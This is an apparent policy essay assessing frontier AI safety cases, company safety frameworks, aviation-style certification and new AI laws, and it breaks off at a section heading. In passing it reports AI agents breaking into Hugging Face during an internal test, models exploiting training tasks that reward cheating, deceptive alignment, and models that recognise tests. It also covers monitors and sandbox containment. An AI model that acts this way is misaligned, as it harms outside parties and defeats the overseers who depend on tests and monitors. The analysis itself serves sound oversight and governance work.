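Khlaaf and West's most precise complaint is about an early version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which described a type of protection in which the company would set a "robustness target" based on a safety case. In traditional practice, the target comes first, from a risk analysis, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. A developer that sets the target in the same document that defends the system can choose one that its safeguards already meet. Khlaaf and West also say that a safety case must show that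 its targets are well founded, so a company may discuss the target there, as long as the target has a basis outside the document.

The wording they quote is now old. By February 2025, the framework required a safety case before general release, which is close to the traditional use of safety cases to support an approval. The complaint about targets doesn't fit this rule very well, but the complaint about thresholds still applies, because the company's own governance body applied the rule and had only the word "adequate" to judge by.

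Anthropic's 2025 policy had the same weakness. It called for an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced risks from misaligned models "to acceptable levels" (quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, 2025). Khlaaf and West object that such claims leave "catastrophe", "undermine" and "autonomously" undefined. Their objection is slightly unfair to the wider literature, since *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), one of the first papers to propose the method for advanced AI, defined catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. But a threshold also needs a probability, and "unlikely to cause a catastrophe" could mean one chance in ten or one in a million.

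Finally, Khlaaf and West say that using the term "safety case" for defense AI implies that the frameworks conform to military standards they do not meet, such as the US Defense Department's MIL-STD-882, which defines levels of acceptable risk. Officials responsible for managing risk might then approve a system that has only "a veneer of safety".

Khlaaf and West are mainly concerned with defense, and the AI Now Institute, which released their work, presents it as a warning about US national security. This focus limits what they have shown. They are right that a frontier framework, which is a general policy about models, can't replace an assessment of a particular targeting aid with its own users and surroundings. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a specific aircraft design and have no procedure for certifying vehicles in general. But only a defense buyer would make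 the mistake of using a framework in place of such an assessment. For an ordinary chatbot, the lack of any threshold matters much more than failure to meet a military standard.

Military officials could adopt Khlaaf and West's remedy now by applying existing standards to AI. Their remedy for general-purpose models would take longer because it requires elected and judicial bodies to agree on tolerable levels of harm, which Khlaaf and West admit can take years or decades. They give developers little guidance on what to do in the meantime.

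OpenAI has since conceded part of their point about who decides. In a proposal reported on December 1, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that society should decide how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a shared limit. OpenAI prefers to base that limit on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. This would be another capability threshold, and perplexity has no fixed relation to the number of people a model might harm, so Starr's question about tolerable deaths would still need an answer.

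### What made safety cases work elsewhere

Feakins and colleagues are more sympathetic to safety cases for AI, which makes their criticism harder to dismiss. They set out the proponents' argument that developers should use safety cases for AI because safety cases have a track record in high-hazard industries and techniques from those industries can transfer to AI. The conclusion follows only if the techniques do transfer. A developer that adopts the name without the techniques can't cite the track record in support, because that record comes from using the techniques.

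The AI version may still be a good method of its own, but then it needs its own evidence, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that its users should describe it differently.

The main omission they find is the system's development. In industries that use safety cases, engineers start writing one when they start the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. Clymer and colleagues instead focused on decisions about deploying a system for a set period, which they call a deployment window. They sort arguments into four kinds: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the controls on it are strong enough, that it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it. A developer could make the first argument from test results alone, without describing how it built the model.

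Feakins and colleagues contrast safety cases written only at release with the way aircraft are made safe. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its design to reduce the chance of harm. Tests, such as those of what happens when a bird strikes an engine, confirm some of those decisions. When developers write a safety case only at release, they argue that the system is safe because nobody has found it doing anything bad.

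Suppose two developers' models get identical results on release tests. One developer kept information about weapons out of the training data and repaired training tasks that rewarded cheating. The other did neither. A safety case based on release tests would be the same for both, although the first model is probably safer in situations that the tests missed. Littlewood and Strigini's arithmetic on short tests is another reason not to rely on release tests alone.

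The best objection, also from their work, is that even for ordinary software there was little hard evidence of how much good practice helps. AI developers have far less experience to draw on, so a long record of careful decisions might show diligence but not much about safety. The York argument establishes that this evidence belongs in a safety case, but not how much weight it should carry.

Feakins and colleagues identify several smaller departures from established practice. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning safety-case arguments into hard standards, whereas British regulators adopted safety cases partly to avoid fixed rules. Benjamin Hilton and co-authors at the UK's AI Security Institute proposed separate cases for different stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", which Feakins and colleagues think would hide how one stage affects another. Hilton's group also implied that arguments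 about an organization's culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suspect these arguments matter more for the most capable systems, because people understand those systems least and depend more on the care of whoever runs them.

Some of the criticism is a little too broad, because leading proponents had included development in their definitions of a safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) wrote that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted design, training and fine-tuning as development. The AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise defined a safety case as covering a particular "training or deployment context". Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl's and Hilton's groups discuss earlier stages, but say they do so briefly, so their complaint is about how far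 the work has progressed.

### The York worked example

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram safety engineers use to lay out arguments. By 2014, about three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation.

The top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The level below it covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. The other is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The argument for each event branches into controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, and every branch ends in a reference to data or results. Other symbols mark where the writer should state a confidence level and where evidence is still missing.

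They also work through one way of reducing the weapons risk:

1. A model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove the subject completely.
2. Training from human feedback teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, to reduce the risk that remains.
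4. The person who owns the risk decides whether to accept what is left, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users more.

This record shows what the developer tried and who accepted the remaining risk, which is useful information that a release test doesn't provide. But steps 2 and 3 are both training methods, and Dung and Mai's comparison suggests that such methods often fail under the same conditions. A full safety case would need to include this as a defeater. The evidence also comes from published research on various systems, so the example can only illustrate how a safety argument for a real model would be laid out.

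The example also doesn't include a threshold. Khlaaf and West would ask how likely a "catastrophic impact" is allowed to be, and Feakins and colleagues don't say. They accept qualitative reasoning as a legitimate method and doubt that many of the quantitative techniques will carry over to AI. The two groups of critics disagree on this, so a developer could satisfy Feakins and colleagues with a careful qualitative argument that Khlaaf and West would reject because it lacked a number.

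The York team relies instead on a British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever owns the risk keeps reducing it until the expense or effort of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The team acknowledges that if a model might cause human extinction, the harm seems infinite, and so does the risk, however small the chance. They offer the principle as a solution, but it doesn't really work, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is grossly disproportionate and the developer could never stop adding them. Someone still has to decide what probability of extinction people will accept.

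### Who took the word on trust

The critics assume that borrowed words gain trust they haven't earned. The spread of that trust can be traced for "safety case". Clymer and colleagues introduced the method to AI as one used in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues cited nuclear power, aviation and autonomous vehicles. According to Feakins and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* and the Singapore Consensus, an international research agenda, then used both papers to define the term. Anthropic and Google DeepMind included safety cases in their frameworks, and AISI made them a research program, with templates built on Clymer's categories. None of the AI work that the York team lists had been formally peer reviewed.

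So precedent from other industries did help the idea spread quickly. That gives the premise some support, but only about how researchers and companies chose a method. For the premise to hold, the vocabulary must also have led readers to believe that an AI system was safer than it was. Khlaaf and West say the terminology "can mislead duty holders", but they don't identify anyone it misled.

The clearest misreading in this literature concerns British military standards. In 2025, Dillon Bowen and colleagues wrote that under these standards an evaluation need only confirm a single compelling safety case, after which testing can stop. Feakins and colleagues call this reading questionable, since the Ministry of Defence requires safety management throughout a system's life. They think the AI version of the method may have caused the confusion. If so, the borrowed term did mislead readers, but it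 made them think less of safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident, was also skeptical of safety cases. He argued that companies should publish risk reports instead, partly because he thinks safety cases are bad for clear thinking.

Aviation provides better evidence that a safety case can earn undeserved trust. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod not long before. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who led an independent review, found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for some 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork. The safety case failed to deal with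 the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft.

Safety engineers call documents like the Nimrod safety case "paper safety", meaning that people produce them to confirm a decision they have already made. People took thirty years of successful Nimrod flights as evidence of safety, as others had done with earlier shuttle flights in the argument about the O-rings. Readers trusted the safety case when they shouldn't have, even though their field had standards, notation and specialists for this kind of document.

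The Nimrod case supports the critics' claim that safety vocabulary can reassure people without good reason. But it also weakens their position, because it suggests that copying aviation's method in full would not be enough for AI companies. The Nimrod team had most of that method available. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI developers could fall into paper safety inadvertently, though they praise the rigor of the researchers' evaluations.

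Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong. British defense authorities rejected the idea. Anthropic has made a similar change on its own with its Risk Reports.

### OpenAI extends the method to training

Proponents mostly answer the York criticism by agreeing that the work is early. Buhl and colleagues discussed what still had to happen before safety cases could inform decisions. Hilton's group published a list of open problems, including which notation to use and what the top claim should be. They also asked how far current training methods encourage deception, the kind of question about development that Feakins and colleagues want a safety case to answer.

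OpenAI then applied the method to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, said that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, OpenAI was writing that it had "introduced new processes such as safety cases", without a caveat beside the phrase.

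The guidelines cover three technical areas, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes them:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that reward cheating, and repair them. Developers track whether a model recognizes tests, and set levels at which this blocks a run.
- **Containment.** Teams attack the sandbox and every service the model can touch, using versions of the model from partway through training.
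- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for misaligned actions and can pause a run automatically.

The most interesting part of the guidelines for a safety engineer is the "dissent report". According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, a second staff member looks for holes in the safety case and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The process therefore includes a step for raising defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail. Clymer and colleagues similarly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticized that idea because engineers designed risk cases to replace safety cases. They are right about the history, but a second document by someone whose task is to disagree seems a sensible precaution against repeating the failures of the Nimrod safety case.

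The guidelines also call for a plan to pause all affected training if a new discovery, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. A safety case that can be invalidated in this way is closer to the living document the York team describes than to a certificate for release.

This goes quite far towards answering the main point made by Feakins and colleagues. Repairing tasks that reward cheating is a decision during development that makes a model safer, and OpenAI would record it before anyone tested the finished product. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they leave out earlier choices about training data and model design. They also leave out deployment, although OpenAI said in November that a model needs a safety review to move from research to internal use, and another before outside release. Separate reviews can work well if someone passes on the doubts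 from each one to the next. Otherwise, OpenAI will have split the safety case in the way the York team warned against.

The guidelines offer less on thresholds. A blocking level for test recognition and a time limit for answering alerts are both measurable, and outsiders could ask whether OpenAI kept to them. But neither is a level of harm that anyone has agreed to accept, so OpenAI has not answered Khlaaf and West's question.

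Dissent reports also need staff who feel free to write them. OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who co-led its safety cases program. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

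In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, whose work it described as complementing its safety cases. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first claim is about how OpenAI built the model, and it addresses the question that Hilton's group had left open a year earlier. The second is the familiar claim that testers looked and found nothing. Apollo will publish its conclusions and limitations, and OpenAI may remove confidential details but can't remove a finding for being unfavorable.

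## Enforcement: who can refuse a launch

Apollo Research can publish an unfavorable finding about OpenAI's models, which gives it some power over the company. An aviation regulator has much more, because it can ground an aircraft. Critics who say that AI safety frameworks lack enforcement usually mean that nobody outside the company can block a launch.

### How an airliner gets permission to fly

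In the United States, nobody may fly a civil aircraft without a current airworthiness certificate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design, then the manufacturer's ability to build to that design, and then each finished airplane. The manufacturer must show that it meets rules the FAA wrote. It can argue with the agency, but no airline may carry passengers on the aircraft in the meantime.

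The FAA doesn't have enough staff to examine everything, so it authorizes some employees of manufacturers to make findings on its behalf. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. An early safety assessment assumed that the flight-control software could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't know. A House committee investigation found cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of problems and didn't tell the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorized employees who responded reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

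The first Boeing 737 MAX crash, in October 2018, killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The second crash killed 157 people in March 2019. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China and the European Union had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

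A regulator with the power to refuse can still approve a dangerous aircraft if it depends on the company for information. But once regulators refused to let the Boeing 737 MAX fly, Boeing had to redesign the system, at a cost of billions of dollars, before the plane could carry passengers again.

### Who decides at each company

For an AI framework, it helps to ask who decides, who can overrule them, who checks their work, and what happens if the company changes the rule.

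Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report and any development or release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust is an oversight body that can appoint a majority of the board, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. It could eventually change who runs the company, but that is a slow way to stop a launch.

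The board and trust must approve a Risk Report themselves only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the claim that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. This gives people outside management a real veto, although management drafts the report and so influences whether the case relies on that claim.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the board reverse a decision by the chief executive or a delegate. During its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that let the safety committee of its nonprofit parent halt a release even where the company's own thresholds would allow it. The committee belongs to OpenAI and is not an outside regulator, but commitments to public officials are harder for OpenAI to drop than a paragraph in a policy.

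Google DeepMind's framework leaves the judgment to corporate governance bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council. In September 2025, the company extended its safety case reviews, which Google employees still conduct, from external launches to some large internal uses.

| | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Who checks | Who changes the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The FAA, partly through authorized company staff | The FAA can later ground the fleet | The FAA and authorized company staff | The FAA, through public rulemaking |
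| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; the trust mostly through its board appointments | Staff, and outside reviewers in some cases | The board, after consulting the trust |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or delegate | The board; the nonprofit's safety committee | Safety Advisory Group, and outside assessors since November 2026 | OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | A corporate governance body | Nobody outside Google | Internal councils | Google |

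All three companies also let their safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind has written that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them too. An aircraft maker can't ask for a lower standard because a competitor's planes are less safe. Anthropic has gone furthest in writing competitors' behavior into its policy.

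### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its original policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing and releasing models if it couldn't put the protections for the next AI Safety Level in place in time. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the AI policy research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund trace what happened to that promise.

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start, but in 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its protections if any other developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. It would then also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

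On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. It kept its existing protections, but many of the stronger ones it once promised for more capable models are now recommendations, including security good enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

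The second reason Williams and Freund report is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have meant very expensive protections or even a pause. Events two weeks before the rewrite suggest that this pressure was real. On February 10, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. The new policy then replaced that threshold with a much higher one. To its credit, Anthropic had also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although the policy required one only above the threshold.

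An aircraft maker doesn't face this temptation, because it doesn't decide which rules apply to its aircraft. The incentive Anthropic describes is at least as strong a reason to take the decision away from the company as it is to remove the consequence.

### What remains of the pause

Anthropic still commits to delaying in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if it would coincide with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress that AI plausibly caused.

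- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similar argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

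Suppose Anthropic builds a highly capable model and a careless rival is a month behind. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no significant lead, and the second doesn't apply because the rival has weak protections. Anthropic therefore has no commitment to delay in the kind of race it describes as a reason for changing the policy. It is still free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as Version 3.1 made explicit, and the current version says that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

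Williams and Freund at first criticized Anthropic for dropping the promise. They think this makes the company more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Keeping it would have required a sacrifice, which would have made it a credible signal that the danger was serious. Admitting to high risk in a Risk Report that justifies a release won't have the same effect. They also worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will weaken them.

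They became more positive on closer study. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the exception already made the promise conditional. Keeping the promise and using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They concluded that admitting the constraint was better than keeping a promise the company wouldn't follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports, which cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use.

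Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, is more critical. He lists the abandoned commitments among conduct he finds hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated concern about safety. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with his own list of costly decisions in favor of safety, including supporting California's AI law and delaying a model called Mythos.

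The defenders are right that nobody outside Anthropic could have enforced the old promise. But outsiders could have seen the company break it, because the policy named protections and a consequence for not having them. This was weak enforcement through reputation, and it depended on the rule being clear enough for people to tell when it was broken. The new policy probably describes more accurately what Anthropic will do, but it gives outsiders fewer ways to show that Anthropic hasn't done it.

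A developer can relax its own rule after failing to meet it, but an airline that missed an inspection couldn't respond by doubling the time between inspections. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer its policy mentioned. The updated policy extended the deadline to six months and dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic had reasons for both changes, since rushed tests are worse and nobody could calculate the buffer with confidence.

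### Outside review of the Risk Reports

Anthropic has added outside checks since then. It must get a full external review if a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In April 2026, it gave the trust the power to demand a review of any report and to approve the reviewers. A reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and it shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue. Reviewers may publish their disagreements with the company if they leave out confidential details.

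Anthropic has had more reviews than the policy requires. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of the February 2026 Risk Report using information that readers of the public version did not have. METR drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from that version and a draft of the company's internal review. It also asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and received answers.

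The timing limits what such a review can do. Under the written procedure, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and trust. The outside reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to complete external reviews before the board and trust consider the report, but doesn't yet require it. Risk Reports also follow their own schedule rather than launch dates, so a reviewer may be assessing a model people have used for weeks.

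A separate outside firm will check roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Anthropic has limited this check to procedure, so the firm could find that the company completed every step correctly without judging whether the resulting decision was safe.

### What binds by law

Unlike the companies' policies, a law can give an outsider power over the decision. Four laws matter here, and they enforce quite different things.

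Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and require the company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or have the company withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

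The Code of Practice is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must meet the Act's requirements another way. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They write the criteria for that judgment, but the Commission can question whether the result satisfies the law.

This is the closest thing to aviation's power to refuse, although it is more like grounding an aircraft than certifying one. A company must notify the Commission of a model in this class and send a risk report, but it doesn't need a certificate before release. The Act requires companies to reduce risk but doesn't set a numerical level. The Commission's powers were four months old in December 2026, and it usually starts by asking for information, so a lack of fines by then would be weak evidence of how it will use those powers.

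California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it. If they significantly change it, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

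California therefore enforces a company's adherence to its own framework, not a level of safety. A developer with a demanding framework takes on more legal risk than one with a vague framework. This can lead a company to separate its legal commitments from its voluntary ones. Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Calvin objects that the compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal use of models. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real".

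There is an innocent explanation: the law defines catastrophic risk in its own way, and a company may not want to rewrite its whole policy around a statute. But most people who want to know Anthropic's safety promises read a different document from the one it wrote for California to enforce.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The legislature's original version would have set a safety standard, though not a numerical one, by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers later removed that prohibition and brought the law much closer to California's. It now requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

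Illinois will require large developers to undergo audits from 2028, an outside check that California's law lacks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its own framework can find that the company broke its rules, but would need a standard written by someone else to find that the rules were too weak.

| Law | What it mainly enforces | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, with no fixed level | Yes, by restricting, withdrawing or recalling it |
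| California SB 53 | Publication, incident reports and adherence to the company's framework | None in the act |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | The legislature removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases |
| Illinois, from 2028 | An outside audit | An audit alone doesn't stop a release |

The EU's maximum fine is also much larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, while California's would be $1 million per violation. A fine that small would deter mostly through the embarrassment of a public case, unless the attorney general could prove a very large number of violations.

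California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He cited 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in, as evidence of "loss of control", and accused the company of putting growth ahead of safety. The suit makes it hard to argue that OpenAI answers to nobody. It could also be the first real test of an AI framework in court, depending on its legal basis. If the suit rests on SB 53, a judge may have to decide whether OpenAI followed its published framework. If it rests on general consumer or business law, the judge could rule on the company's conduct while giving the framework little consideration.

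### The accord and the evaluators

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, 2026, has no legal force. The signatories promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company that breaks this promise does not face a fine or lose permission to operate.

Earlier that month, Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, and Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies have since given evaluators access, on different terms.

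Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that METR's access had begun. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

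Evaluators' rights vary. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic apparently became more flexible as the talks continued.

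OpenAI followed on November 16. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report OpenAI's refusal to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

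Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can see only models and documents OpenAI has approved. The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its framing with some care. But OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz thinks the assessors are good choices and the work is valuable, but that the arrangement falls short of what Altman pledged.

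These arrangements reverse aviation's system of delegation. The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees act for the regulator, whereas AI companies let outsiders work inside the company. The outsiders have less reason to hide bad news than Boeing's employees had, since their careers don't depend on the product. But they depend on the company for access and have no authority to stop a release. Six well-informed METR employees could correct the kind of ignorance that led the FAA to approve the MAX, but someone else would have to act on what they found.

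Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that the industry should have this role at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives create a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was leading that race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow the race down.

Amodei has since accepted much of this. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block a launch, a training run or an internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, and compliance would be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than any federal law. That differs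 from a draft bill Anthropic had earlier shared with Congress, which Calvin criticized for overriding significant parts of state law and making it very hard for the federal government to block a model.

Some critics want more, including Representative Greg Casar, who is quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* supporting a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". Mowshowitz likes the proposed audits but doubts they would be effective, because a company determined to game a risk report could probably do so. If Congress passed the proposal, the United States would have something much closer to aircraft certification than any current American law provides.

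### Which documents still lack enforcement

"No enforcement" is still broadly accurate for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's framework. Outsiders can examine some of the work, but each company decides whether to launch a model and can rewrite its own policy. The description is less accurate for OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI has promised two attorneys general that a safety committee can halt a release. The White House accord is voluntary.

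When companies write safety frameworks to comply with the law, regulators have some power to enforce them. California can penalize a developer for departing from its published framework, and the European Commission can go further and take a model off the market. An EU regulator could therefore act on a safety margin it found inadequate, but an American regulator has no comparable power.

Even the European power comes too late to prevent some of the harms that most worry critics. The AI Act's duties mainly concern models placed on the EU market, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no launch for a regulator to refuse. Aviation has less of this problem because even a test flight needs the regulator's permission. In the United States, the manufacturer must obtain an experimental certificate from the FAA, which can limit where the aircraft flies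 and who may be on board.

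## Whether partial adoption disciplines decisions

A company may follow its own rule even when nobody outside can make it do so. The main defense of the frameworks relies on this. Its supporters can grant that the safety margins have no units and that the layers may fail together, and still hold that a half-built procedure leads to better decisions than no procedure. The defense has four premises:

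1. A rule written in advance fixes what a company will test for.
2. It forces someone to make a judgment and record it.
3. It lets outsiders see when the company departs from it.
4. All of this holds even when the rule's terms are imprecise.

If the premises are true, companies with frameworks should sometimes take safety measures they would otherwise have skipped, and some of their published decisions should show this.

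### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer agrees to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous ability, and to delay the model if those protections aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky explained the idea for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He had helped METR develop it and argue for it in 2023, when the first companies published such policies, and he led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy.

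In his worked example, the dangerous ability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. In his notes, he specifies that the person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and that a substantial chance might be anything above 10%. A developer whose model has this ability may release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release the model or even keep it.

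Karnofsky thought that people who disagree about AI risk could agree on such a rule. Those who expect the dangerous ability soon would expect protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive would expect to pay for little more than the tests. A developer can also plan around the rule by forecasting when its models will have the ability and hiring people to prepare the protections in time.

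He didn't expect voluntary rules to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities, and he thought the approach would eventually need outside auditors and regulation. He also accepted "escape clauses" that let a developer drop its commitments if a less careful rival was about to overtake it. Even in this early version of the defense, then, he expected the rules to give way under enough pressure and claimed only that they would do some good before that happened.

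### How much the companies have adopted

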